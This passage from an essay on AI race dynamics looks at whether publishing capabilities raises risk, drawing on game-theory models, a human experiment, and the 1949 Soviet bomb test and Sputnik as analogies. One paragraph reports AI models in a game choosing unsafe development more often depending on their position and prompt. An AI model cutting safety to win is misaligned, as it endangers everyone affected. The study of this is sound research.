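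Limits on use would reduce the second danger. To collect 16 million exchanges through ten thousand researchers, a rival would need 1,600 from each. If each person were limited to 1,600, a rival that recruited a hundred researchers could collect 160,000, about DeepSeek's February total, though from a stronger model. It is harder to limit what a rival learns from a conversation with an employee.

### The atomic spies

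Kokotajlo compares secret AGI development to the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, which he says stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. That is nearly right. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington state, and the Secretary of War persuaded him to drop it. A few congressional leaders learned of the bomb in 1944, when the project needed money, but most members voted for the funds without knowing their purpose.

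Meanwhile, scientists inside the project were informing Moscow. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled to Britain, began passing on British bomb research in 1941. He joined Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs, in August 1944. That autumn Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist there, offered to help the Soviet Union. In June 1945, six weeks before the first test, Fuchs gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Both men knew from doing the work that it was worth passing on, so public silence about capabilities offers little protection against insiders like them.

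In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that spies had saved the Soviet programme at least 18 months. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, judged that without the stolen information the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, instead of 1949. Both estimates are guesses about how long the programme would have taken without spying. Holloway also thought that uranium supply affected the pace more than anything else. The Soviet Union had the description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, but did not have enough uranium to start even an experimental reactor until December 1946. A stolen design saves little time while the thief is waiting for materials, and a stolen training method might likewise save little time for an AI company short of chips.

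The Soviet case supports only part of Kokotajlo's argument. Soviet spies did find out about the American bomb project, but their reports did not make Stalin race as hard as he could, and his own project stayed small until after Hiroshima. Even allowing for the war against Germany, the case shows that a government can have accurate secret reports for years and do much less than it does after a public demonstration.

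An announcement would therefore add little today only if China is already doing nearly all it can, which is uncertain. In April 2026, Epoch AI saw signs of a stronger push towards AGI in China's latest Five-Year Plan, but still considered it an open question how hard China would pursue AGI.

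## Racing when each side knows who is ahead

A rival already working towards the same goal can still learn from a disclosure how far ahead or behind it is. Knowing this may change how hard the rival works and how careful it is, since a developer can often go faster by testing less. Economists and political scientists have built models of this choice between speed and safety. In these models, knowing who is ahead can make a race much safer or much more dangerous, depending on how close the competitors are and how much a small lead is worth.

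### A race without luck

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of building an AI that works and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone.

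The three researchers worked out what the teams would choose if no team knew any team's capability, if each team knew only its own, and if every team knew all of them. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 3 and a team loses 90% of the prize's value if a rival wins safely.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
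| 2 | 0% | 13% | 27% |
| 3 | 0% | 20% | 37% |
| 5 | 33% | 46% | 51% |

With two teams, making capabilities public doubles the risk. With five it adds only a few points, because a crowded race is dangerous anyway.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information increases the danger, but their model has exceptions. In one, μ is 0.5, so teams differ little in capability, and a team loses only half the prize's value when a rival wins safely. The chance of disaster in a two-team race is then 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each also knows the other's. They acknowledge these exceptions and recommend encouraging teams to share what they know when enmity and differences in capability are both low.

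### Enmity and decisiveness

In that race the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues rebuilt the model to include the luck involved in real research. In their version, two states compete to build a dangerous military technology. Each has a capability x, chooses a safety level s, and performs at x − s. As before, the winner's technology works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

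A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its technology works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, where η measures enmity. When η is 1, a state finds its rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be high because the states are old enemies, or because the technology would give the winner great power over the loser. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany.

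Decisiveness, or m, is how strongly performance affects who wins. A state with performance k₁ beats one with performance k₂ with probability

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

If m is 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning. A state whose performance is 0.1 better than its rival's wins 55% of the time when m is 2, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, luck stops affecting the result and the model reduces to the two-team version of Armstrong and colleagues' race.

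Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low while nobody knows which ideas will work, and high when a new technology is an improved version of an old one. Decisiveness can also rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so a government could hardly tell what it would gain by spending more. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea.

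### What a known lead is worth

The effect of knowing the gap is easiest to see when m is very high, so that the better performer almost certainly wins. Suppose both states know that the leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, the chance that its technology works, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)s.

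The laggard therefore holds back as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − η)s, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/η. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake, so it chooses s = Δ/η, or s = 1 if Δ/η is more than 1.

With η at 0.9, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.11, so the race ends in disaster 89% of the time. A lead of 0.5 gives 0.56, and a lead of 0.9 or more lets the leader be completely safe. A leader only 0.1 ahead would risk losing if it were more cautious. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, for example, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is worth far more to the laggard than the 0.05 it would get from the leader's victory. When enmity is lower, with η at 0.2, the same lead of 0.1 supports a safety level of 0.5, because the laggard minds losing much less.

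When the gap is wide, however, only the leader feels less pressure to cut safety. In this limit the laggard's safety level is 1 − η times the leader's, so with η at 0.9 it never rises above 0.1. This low safety level does no harm as long as the laggard is sure to lose.

Close races are safer when luck plays a larger part in who wins, which corresponds to a lower m. For two states that know they are exactly equal, the model's equations imply a safety level of 2/(mη), up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, both states are completely safe when m is 2, but they choose a safety level of 0.37 when m is 6 and 0.11 when m is 20. Cutting a corner reduces safety by the same amount in each case, but it raises the chance of winning much less when m is low.

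But luck gives even a distant laggard some chance to win. When m is 6 and the leader is ahead by 0.5, solving the equations gives safety levels of about 0.63 for the leader and 0.29 for the laggard, who wins 28% of the time. The chance of disaster is about 46%, compared with 63% for equal states. A wide, public gap therefore makes the race safer than a tie, though by less than the leader's caution alone would suggest.

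### Hiding capabilities from rivals

If each state knows its own capability but not its rival's, it can't respond to the gap between them and has to judge from its own capability whether it is likely to be ahead. Strong states can be cautious, while weak ones take fewer precautions. When m is very high, a state's safety level is x/(1 + η), again up to a maximum of 1.

Publishing both states' capabilities can therefore help or harm, depending on which states are racing. The table compares three pairs, with η at 0.9 and m very high.

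| Capabilities of the two states | Winner's safety if each knows only its own capability | Winner's safety if both know both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 and 1.2 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| 1.3 and 0.3 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The first pair would be much better off not knowing how close they are, while the other two benefit from learning that they are far apart. Anyone choosing a disclosure policy before knowing the gap has to average over all the possible pairs.

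Emery-Xu and colleagues compared private and public knowledge at different levels of decisiveness (m), with μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9. When m is close to 0, nobody takes risks and information makes no difference. As m rises, private knowledge is at first more dangerous than public knowledge, but above about m = 6 public knowledge is more dangerous.

The danger comes from different states depending on whether capabilities are public or private. When capabilities are public, it comes mostly from close rivals, who cut corners because a small edge would decide the race. If luck makes that edge less reliable, they quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, the danger comes mostly from weak states that expect to be behind. A little more luck barely improves their prospects, so they become careful more slowly.

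The figure of 6 applies only to this example, and even here the harm from publicity above m = 6 disappears as m becomes very high. In that limit, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas put the chance of disaster at 49% for both private and public knowledge when μ is 1.44. When μ is 3, they give the 13% against 27% shown earlier. The harm therefore depends on how widely capabilities vary as well as on decisiveness.

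For AI, the private case resembles METR's inspection in early 2026, when METR told each company about its own models without inviting comparisons with the others. Publishing everyone's internal test scores would be closer to the public case. In this model of the race, publication is better if the race is not very decisive.

Emery-Xu and colleagues leaned towards openness while a technology is new and its progress uncertain. They wrote in 2023 and cited a survey in which experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at every job task by 2060. They admit that decisiveness is hard to measure, but suggest that competitors who confidently expect rapid progress probably believe it is high. Many people at the leading AI companies now expect much faster progress than those experts did. By that test, the race has become more decisive, which weakens the model's case for publishing capabilities.

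### Not knowing one's own capability

In both models, oddly, states are never worse off if they don't know their own capabilities either. With μ at 1.44, η at 0.9 and m very high, two states that know neither capability each choose a safety level of 0.8. If each learns only its own capability, even the strongest possible state chooses just 0.76.

A state that doesn't know who is ahead has an even chance of being the stronger one, and so an even chance of winning and then suffering from its own cuts to safety. A state that knows it is weak seldom wins, so it seldom suffers from its own carelessness and takes more risks. Strong states have to guard against weak ones that take these risks. Strong states also use some of their extra capability to be safer, which leaves them closer together in performance. A small cut in safety therefore lets a strong state overtake more possible rivals than it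 would if it didn't know who was ahead.

This is hard to use as advice. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI researchers were ignorant in the relevant sense, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies that constantly test their models know much more, and they could hardly make those models safe without testing them.

### How far the models can be trusted

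In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against relying too much on any single model, including theirs. As some evidence for their model, they noted that top AI laboratories at the time regularly published their results and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to what they took Armstrong and colleagues' model to predict. They attributed this to uncertainty about how research would turn out, but low enmity between companies would explain it equally well.

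A more serious difficulty is that these models assume everyone already knows that someone will build the technology, and that no team can join or leave the race. A real announcement may show that the technology is feasible as well as reveal a team's position, and so attract new competitors. Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest how much this could matter. A race between two teams with private capabilities carries a 13% risk in the first table. If publication reveals both teams' capabilities and attracts a third team whose capability is also public, the risk rises to 37%.

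The models also compare a race in which both sides know both capabilities with one in which neither knows the other's. If only one company publishes its scores, the race fits neither case, because its rivals learn the size of the gap and it does not. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave both voluntary disclosure and spying to later research. The competitors in their model also never doubt what they learn, whereas a real rival may suspect that an announcement is a bluff.

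Each state chooses its safety level once, so it can't slow down in response to its rival doing so. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and stop, and finds that transparency can help or hinder restraint. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose repeatedly between normal and accelerated development. Both have complete information about the payoffs and risks, so the model can't show what happens when one country learns something new.

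Capability is fixed too, so the laggard cannot catch up. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), by contrast, technical knowledge grows by chance over time and the laggard may overtake the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that an earlier version of that research found that a larger gap makes the race safer when enmity is low but more dangerous when enmity is high. This challenges the idea that a leader can calm a bitter enemy by showing how far ahead it is. A laggard that dreads losing and still has time to overtake may take greater risks.

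A losing project may also run dangerous tests and cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended their model so that overall safety is a weighted average of the two states' safety choices. The more weight the loser's choice carries, the less careful both states become, because each still bears all the lost speed from its own caution but gets less of the benefit. In the limit described above, two states that don't know their capabilities choose a safety level of 0.8 if only the winner's choice counts, and 0.44 if both choices count equally.

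The paper's historical evidence is weaker than its mathematics. The paper presents the missile race and the space race as dangerous cases, and two nuclear cases as calm ones. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme from the 1970s until it dismantled its weapons in 1990 and 1991, and this secrecy did not set off a race. Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons but did not, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute partly to the wide, public gap between them and the nuclear powers.

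South Africa is an odd example of a small hidden gap, since the United States and the Soviet Union were decades ahead of it. The other two countries also risked international retaliation if they raced and stood to receive technology transfers if they did not. These cases mostly concern whether a state raced at all and how much it built. In the model, the race and the budgets are given and a state chooses how to divide its effort between speed and safety, so the cases don't really test it.

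### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when they can see who is ahead. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved a player one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved a player 1.5 steps.

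Choosing Unsafe also earned more immediately. A player who chose Unsafe against a Safe opponent earned 2.4 units, while the opponent earned 0.6. Each player earned 2 units if both chose Unsafe and 1 if both chose Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2. Only the winner then risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, if they had chosen it every time.

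The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. Neither of the preregistered effects appeared. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their scores on a separate test of risk appetite did not predict their choices. They added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

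The results about position come from exploratory analysis. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. A player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would choose it about 43% of the time when one step ahead and 57% when one step behind. This effect is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice.

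The estimate also changes sign after a player's own Unsafe move, with players who were ahead becoming slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. In the simpler analysis, which doesn't separate these situations, players who were ahead took slightly more risks on average, though this could be chance. The paper's title therefore overstates its evidence.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the human data, winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Cause and effect are hard to separate because Unsafe moves put players ahead.

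Pham and colleagues also had AI models play the game, with up to five competitors, and found that the models did not all respond the same way to their position in the race. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% when last. When the prompt described its company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading or tied (63%) than when last (50%).

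The main limitation of the human experiment for studying disclosure is that every player could always see the opponent's progress. Fernández Domingos and Han had no comparison group without this information, so they couldn't measure the effect of revealing it. A direct test would hide the opponent's progress from some pairs.

The experiment is also a weak test of the claim that close races are the most dangerous. The analysis tests for a steady rise or fall in risk-taking as a player moves from behind to ahead, so it would miss a peak when the players are level. The players had identical abilities, and a setback hurt only the winner, whereas in the models a disaster hurts everyone.

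The opponent's previous choice predicted a player's behaviour better than the player's position in the race did. If the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the odds that a player would do so were about 2.4 times as high, equivalent to a probability of 70% rather than 50%. This is an association, and the players may have influenced each other in earlier rounds. But it suggests that a developer may respond more to news that its rival is cutting corners than to news that its rival is ahead, and a capability score shows only whether the rival is ahead.

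## The Soviet atomic test of 1949

In September 1949 the American government discovered that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, years before most American analysts expected one. The United States had built such bombs since 1945, so it already knew they were possible. It learned that its lead was much shorter than it had thought. The discovery was therefore almost purely a position signal, which Stalin had not meant to send.

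### What each side expected

The historian Michael Gordin explained in a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010) that American guesses about how long the atomic monopoly would last ranged from two years to forever. Forecasters had only two examples, the United States, which had built a bomb in three and a half years, and Germany, which had never built one. General Groves of the Manhattan Project estimated that the Soviet Union would need 20 years, partly because he had bought up 97% of the world's known uranium. He couldn't cite this to persuade anyone because it was secret. Physicists who knew their Soviet colleagues tended to guess about five years.

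The official estimate was more precise but had no better basis. In July 1948 the director of the CIA told President Truman that the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, and that mid-1950 was remotely possible. According to Burr (2009), who edited declassified documents on the test, CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the bomb had gone off. The bomb was late by Soviet plans, however. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific head, had first promised it for 1947.

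### Why Stalin kept silent

The test took place on 29 August 1949 in Kazakhstan and used up the only bomb the Soviet Union had. Stalin did not announce it. Burr, drawing on Holloway's research, writes that Soviet leaders did not want to give the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons work, and did not know that the Americans could detect a test from outside the country. American detection flights had become routine only that spring.

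Stalin may also have feared an attack before he had an arsenal to respond with. Holloway, as quoted in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), took the secrecy as a sign that Stalin did not think the test had made his country secure. But Holloway also found that in the late 1940s Stalin thought the next war was 20 or 30 years off and could see that the Americans were demobilising. Fear of an American speed-up therefore explains the secrecy better than fear of an imminent attack.

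The test stayed secret for five days, until 3 September, when an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. The detection system's 111 earlier alarms had all had natural causes, such as earthquakes, so the Air Force sent more planes and asked the British to sample the air as it drifted east. By mid-September most of the officials who knew about the samples were convinced that the dust had come from an atomic bomb, but Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, was not. On 19 September a panel of eminent scientists reviewed the evidence and accepted that it had.

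### Why Truman spoke

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built America's nuclear weapons, wanted Truman to announce the news at once. *Atomic Shield* (1972), the Commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes how its chairman, David Lilienthal, flew back from holiday to press the case on 20 September. Truman preferred to wait because Britain had just devalued the pound, strikes were looming at home, the United Nations General Assembly was meeting in New York, and he was still not certain that the Russians had a bomb.

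Truman announced the test anyway three days later. He said that the American people were entitled to know, but he also had practical reasons. About 300 people already knew, and the Commission's advisers thought a leak was inevitable. The Joint Chiefs of Staff urged him to speak, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*. History News Network adds that the White House wanted to pre-empt any triumphant announcement from the Kremlin. Truman could probably have kept the secret for a few more weeks at most, so his decision mainly affected who broke the news and in what tone.

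*Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949) mentioned only "an atomic explosion" and presented it as something the government had always expected. Truman gave no date and did not explain how the Americans knew about it. Soviet spies at the British embassy later supplied that explanation.

TASS, the Soviet news agency, replied within two days without admitting to a test. It suggested that the Americans might have noticed blasting for canals, mines and power stations. It also claimed that the Soviet Union had possessed the secret of the bomb since 1947. *RUSSIA AND THE ATOMIC BOMB*, a newspaper report of the time, states that TASS added there was no ground for alarm. Officials in Washington doubted the 1947 claim because their instruments would have picked up an earlier test, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *GRAVE DOUBTS HELD*.

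The boast fits a wider Soviet policy. Holloway describes Stalin as determined to deny the United States any diplomatic advantage from its bomb by showing that he could not be intimidated. Before the announcement, silence served that purpose well enough. Afterwards, admitting that the Soviet Union had built one bomb and used it in the test would have calmed the Americans but exposed Stalin's weakness, so he exaggerated.

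### More bombs, then a bigger bomb

Most American newspapers took the news calmly. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did not, and some members talked vaguely of military reprisals.

The government first responded by expanding the bomb production already under way. The American stockpile had grown from 9 bombs in 1946 to 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, and officials were working on a plan to expand production when the dust samples came in. Hewlett and Duncan judge that the Soviet test gave them an impressive new argument for the plan, which Truman approved on 19 October. It mainly covered a plant at Oak Ridge for enriching uranium, which Lilienthal thought might cost $350 million, and up to $30 million of waterworks for a reactor at Hanford. Truman refused to ask Congress for extra money immediately, partly because a rushed request would make the government look more worried than he wanted.

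The hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, was a bigger step. It would use an ordinary atomic bomb to set off fusion in a form of hydrogen, and physicists expected it to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Scientists at Los Alamos had studied the idea for years without finding a way to make it work. On 30 September Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, drafted a memorandum arguing that America had lost its absolute superiority and kept only a relative lead, which would shrink. He argued that it needed a "quantum jump" to regain its old position. A few days later he raised the matter with a White House adviser, who found that Truman seemed to know nothing about the Super and wanted more information quickly.

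The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez were lobbying officials and congressmen for the Super. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, was dismayed. He wrote to a colleague that the Super's technical prospects were not much better than seven years earlier, but that Congress had been looking for an answer to the Russians since 23 September and had now found one. The Soviet test had affected the American government much as Hiroshima had affected Stalin's. It made the government want the weapon more but did little to change the odds of building it.

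Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee, the Commission's panel of scientists, which met from 28 to 30 October. The committee judged that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a Super within five years, but all eight members present opposed an all-out programme. Six called the Super a weapon of genocide and wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join in a pledge not to build it. The committee argued that if the Soviet Union built one anyway, America's ordinary atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. It did support responding to the Soviet test in other ways, and asked for more bomb material and for atomic weapons that armies could use on a battlefield.

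The commissioners split three to two, with Lilienthal in the majority against developing the "Super" bomb. In their memorandum to Truman, published as Lilienthal (1949), *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, they accepted that the Russians knew the basic ideas and could probably build a Super about as fast as the Americans could. They also reported that building Supers might not let the United States destroy a much larger area by 1956 than the same effort spent on ordinary bombs would. Gordon Dean objected that publicly renouncing the weapon would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. He and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first, and to build the weapon if that failed.

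On 31 January 1950 Truman decided to go ahead with developing the hydrogen bomb. The same day he told the State and Defense departments to review American strategy in the light of the Soviet bomb. The review produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68* in April 1950. *NSC 68* concluded that Soviet atomic weapons had "greatly intensified" the threat, and that within four or five years the Soviet Union might be able to deliver a devastating surprise attack. It called for a rapid build-up of military, political and economic strength.

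Its forecast of the Soviet stockpile was 10 to 20 bombs by mid-1950, 25 to 40 by mid-1951 and 200 by mid-1954. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. American analysts, who had expected the first bomb later than it came, then overestimated how quickly others would follow, because they could use the dust on the filters to identify what had exploded but not to estimate how many more bombs there were.

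### Test, publicity, spies and war

The test was not the only thing to alarm Washington in these months, and the order of events helps to separate the causes.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 23 September 1949 | Truman announces the Soviet explosion |
| 19 October 1949 | Truman approves the production plan |
| 31 January 1950 | Truman approves work on the hydrogen bomb |
| 4 February 1950 | Klaus Fuchs appears in court in Britain |
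| April 1950 | Officials complete NSC 68 |
| June 1950 | The Korean War begins |

Neither the Korean War nor the public outcry over Fuchs's spying can explain the hydrogen bomb decision, because both came after it. Fuchs confessed in January, so a few officials may have known about him before the decision, but by then the campaign for the bomb was four months old. The Soviet test best explains the timing, though it had its effect through people who already wanted the weapon, such as Teller, who had been interested in it for years. Gordin argues that the test changed the world less than people often suppose, and mostly gave a strong new argument to Americans who wanted to escalate the Cold War.

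The wider military build-up is harder to attribute to the test. Johnson kept cutting the defence budget after the test, despite pressure from Congress and the public. *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, notes that NSC 68 was also a response to the Berlin blockade, Soviet control of Eastern Europe and the Communist victory in China. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the purpose of NSC 68 was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of the government, which suggests that much of the government still needed persuading seven months after the announcement. The big increase in American forces came with the Korean War.

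The test may also have helped cause the Korean War. Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, asked Stalin whether he could now invade the South without risking an American nuclear attack, and Stalin agreed although he had no bombs to spare. Gordin thinks there is a lot of evidence that the test was a major motive, but says the question will remain unclear without the North Korean archives. If he is right, the test contributed to the American build-up both by frightening Americans and by making the Communist side bolder.

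Truman's announcement probably did less to advance the Super than the discovery of the Soviet test did. Strauss, the Joint Chiefs and the Commission all had the evidence through secret channels and could have argued for the Super without a public announcement. Publicity added pressure to act. Dean warned his colleagues that Congress and the public would expect specific proposals, and the Berkeley physicists began lobbying only after the announcement. But announcing the test also let Truman set a calm tone, which a leak would not have allowed.

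If the Americans had not detected the test, they might have gone on planning for a Soviet bomb in 1953. Los Alamos had not planned its work around one as early as 1949, and advocates of a crash programme would have lacked their main argument. Stalin was therefore probably right that secrecy would delay an American response.

### When the leader is the one who reveals

The events of 1949 are evidence about how a leader responds when it sees a laggard catching up. A leading AI project that discloses its capabilities informs rivals that are behind, and they may respond differently. The United States had spare money, reactors, experienced scientists and a more powerful weapon already under study, whereas a laggard may have no next step within reach. The United States was also losing a monopoly, which a laggard does not have. The case is a better guide to how an American AI company might react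 to a surprisingly strong Chinese model than to how a Chinese company might react to an American one.

The United States, the leader in this rivalry, did make two disclosures. The first came in July 1945 at the Potsdam conference, where Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force but did not say it was atomic. Stalin already knew about the project, and Gordin argues that hearing only part of the truth made him more suspicious. Three Soviet memoirs report Stalin saying, in effect, that his own project must now speed up, though he ordered no great expansion until after Hiroshima. Holloway thinks a franker statement might have made later relations less hostile, but he doubts it would have stopped Stalin from wanting a bomb and allows that Stalin might have taken it as a threat.

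The second was Truman's public decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb. Holloway found that it made the Soviet effort more urgent. By contrast, *Research note*, an article in International Security, observes that Soviet writers do not cite the decision as a stimulus and that Soviet choices seem to have followed internal pressures. Gordin believes the Soviet Union would almost certainly have built a hydrogen bomb even if the United States had not. The announcement may therefore have sped up Soviet work on the bomb, but that work would probably have happened without it.

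## Sputnik and the American response

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit. Sputnik weighed 184 pounds and carried a radio transmitter that listeners around the world could hear. The American government had been expecting a Soviet satellite for almost two years, and it learned much less from Sputnik than it had from the radioactive dust that revealed the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. Yet within a year it had set up two new agencies, raised defence spending by about $2 billion and begun a large programme of federal aid to education. Much of the pressure for these measures came from people who had not had access to the president's information.

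### What Eisenhower knew

Both countries had made their plans public. In July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme due to run from July 1957 to December 1958. The Soviet Union soon said it would do the same.

Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, used CIA records to trace the warnings that followed. In December 1955 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 it brought the date forward to that year. In May the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, briefed President Eisenhower on activity at Tyuratam, a second missile range that U-2 spy planes had photographed. Sputnik later took off from there. The CIA never had a firm date, and a report it issued on 30 September left the impression that no launch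 was imminent. But the minutes of the National Security Council (1957) for 10 October record Dulles saying that the launch "had not come as a surprise".

Donald Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, told the same meeting that Soviet rocketry was more advanced than the Americans had thought. But Eisenhower also had evidence from U-2 flights that the Soviet Union was still testing its intercontinental missiles and had made no preparations to deploy them. According to *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter in a 2024 book on Eisenhower, the Soviets were at most a few months ahead.

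The United States could have launched a satellite first. In September 1956 an army rocket designed by Wernher von Braun's team climbed 682 miles, high enough to release a satellite, but the army had warned von Braun not to put one on board. The administration had chosen Vanguard, a new navy rocket for scientific use, so that satellites would not interfere with military missiles. Several advisers thought this too slow. In 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, one of Eisenhower's assistants, had called the satellite a race "we cannot afford to lose", but Eisenhower did not see it as a race.

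For him, then, Sputnik was no feasibility signal, and only a weak position signal.

### How Moscow came to exploit it

The Soviet engineers wanted to be first. According to *Korolev's Triple Play* (Harford, 1997), their chief designer, Sergei Korolev, had planned a large scientific satellite, but when it fell behind schedule, his team built a very simple one in about a month. When the commission in charge of the rocket hesitated, Korolev proposed asking the Communist Party's leaders whether they wanted the Soviet Union to be first in the world, and nobody on the commission wanted to be blamed for the delay if the leaders said yes.

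The Kremlin was less interested. A colleague of Korolev's recalled that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, regarded Sputnik as just another Korolev launch. On 5 October the party newspaper, Pravda, reported the launch in a short item headed "Tass Report". The next day Sputnik filled almost the whole front page, and the lead story was an American scientist's message of congratulation. Boris Chertok, who worked on the rocket, said in The Moscow Times' *Space Race Started With a Cosmic Blunder* (2017) that "we did not expect this reaction at all".

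The Globalist's *America and Sputnik* portrays the Soviets as more calculating, with scientists posted around the world to maximise the impact. They may have prepared to publicise a success, but Pravda's first report suggests that they badly underestimated how valuable it would be.

Once Khrushchev understood how much Sputnik had alarmed the West, he ordered another satellite in time for the anniversary of the Russian Revolution on 7 November. Korolev's team launched it on 3 November. The satellite weighed 1,121 pounds and carried a dog. The alarm in the West had therefore sped up the Soviet Union as well as the United States.

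Khrushchev also told the New York Times that the Americans had no intercontinental missile, because if they had one they would easily have launched a satellite. This was a bad inference, because the Americans had deliberately kept their satellite and missile programmes separate. Sputnik was also a poor guide to Soviet missiles. Harford explains that the rocket had much more lifting power than it needed because its designers had started work before anyone knew how heavy its nuclear warhead would be. Soviet guidance systems lagged behind American ones. The launch was good evidence of how much a Soviet rocket could lift, but not of how accurately it could hit a target or how many such rockets there were.

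### What the United States did

At a press conference on 9 October, Eisenhower said that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". The National Security Council agreed the next day to stick to the existing satellite plan. But Eisenhower had already asked for an army rocket as a backup, according to a NASA history. The order reached von Braun's team a month later, after the second Soviet launch.

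| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7 November 1957 | Eisenhower announces the appointment of a presidential science adviser, James Killian |
| 6 December 1957 | A Vanguard rocket explodes on the launch pad in front of the press |
| 7 January 1958 | Eisenhower asks Congress for $1.26 billion in new funds for missiles and air defence |
| 31 January to 1 February 1958 | An army rocket puts Explorer 1, the first American satellite, into orbit overnight |
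| February 1958 | The Defense Department puts its space work under the new Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) |
| 29 July 1958 | Eisenhower signs the law creating NASA to run civilian space programmes |
| 2 September 1958 | Eisenhower signs the National Defense Education Act, proposed at $1.6 billion over four years |

*Eisenhower Asks For Funds For Missiles* (N.Z. Press Association) reported the January request. The total increase in defence spending, about $2 billion, was well below what some of Eisenhower's advisers wanted. The Gaither Committee, which he had asked to study fallout shelters, had called in November for spending an extra $3 billion to $5 billion a year for five years. *Sputnik Moments* (Wang, 2015) notes that federal spending on research and development rose steeply for about a decade. Scientists could now appeal to national prestige when asking for money, and they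 won funding this way for a $100 million particle accelerator at Stanford.

Some of this would have happened without Sputnik. American spending on missiles had already grown from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957. Marion Folsom, the official responsible for education, recalled that the plan to promote mathematics and science teaching predated Sputnik. *Eisenhower's Parallel Track* (Shanahan, 2014) argues that Eisenhower's space policy was not a reaction to the satellite.

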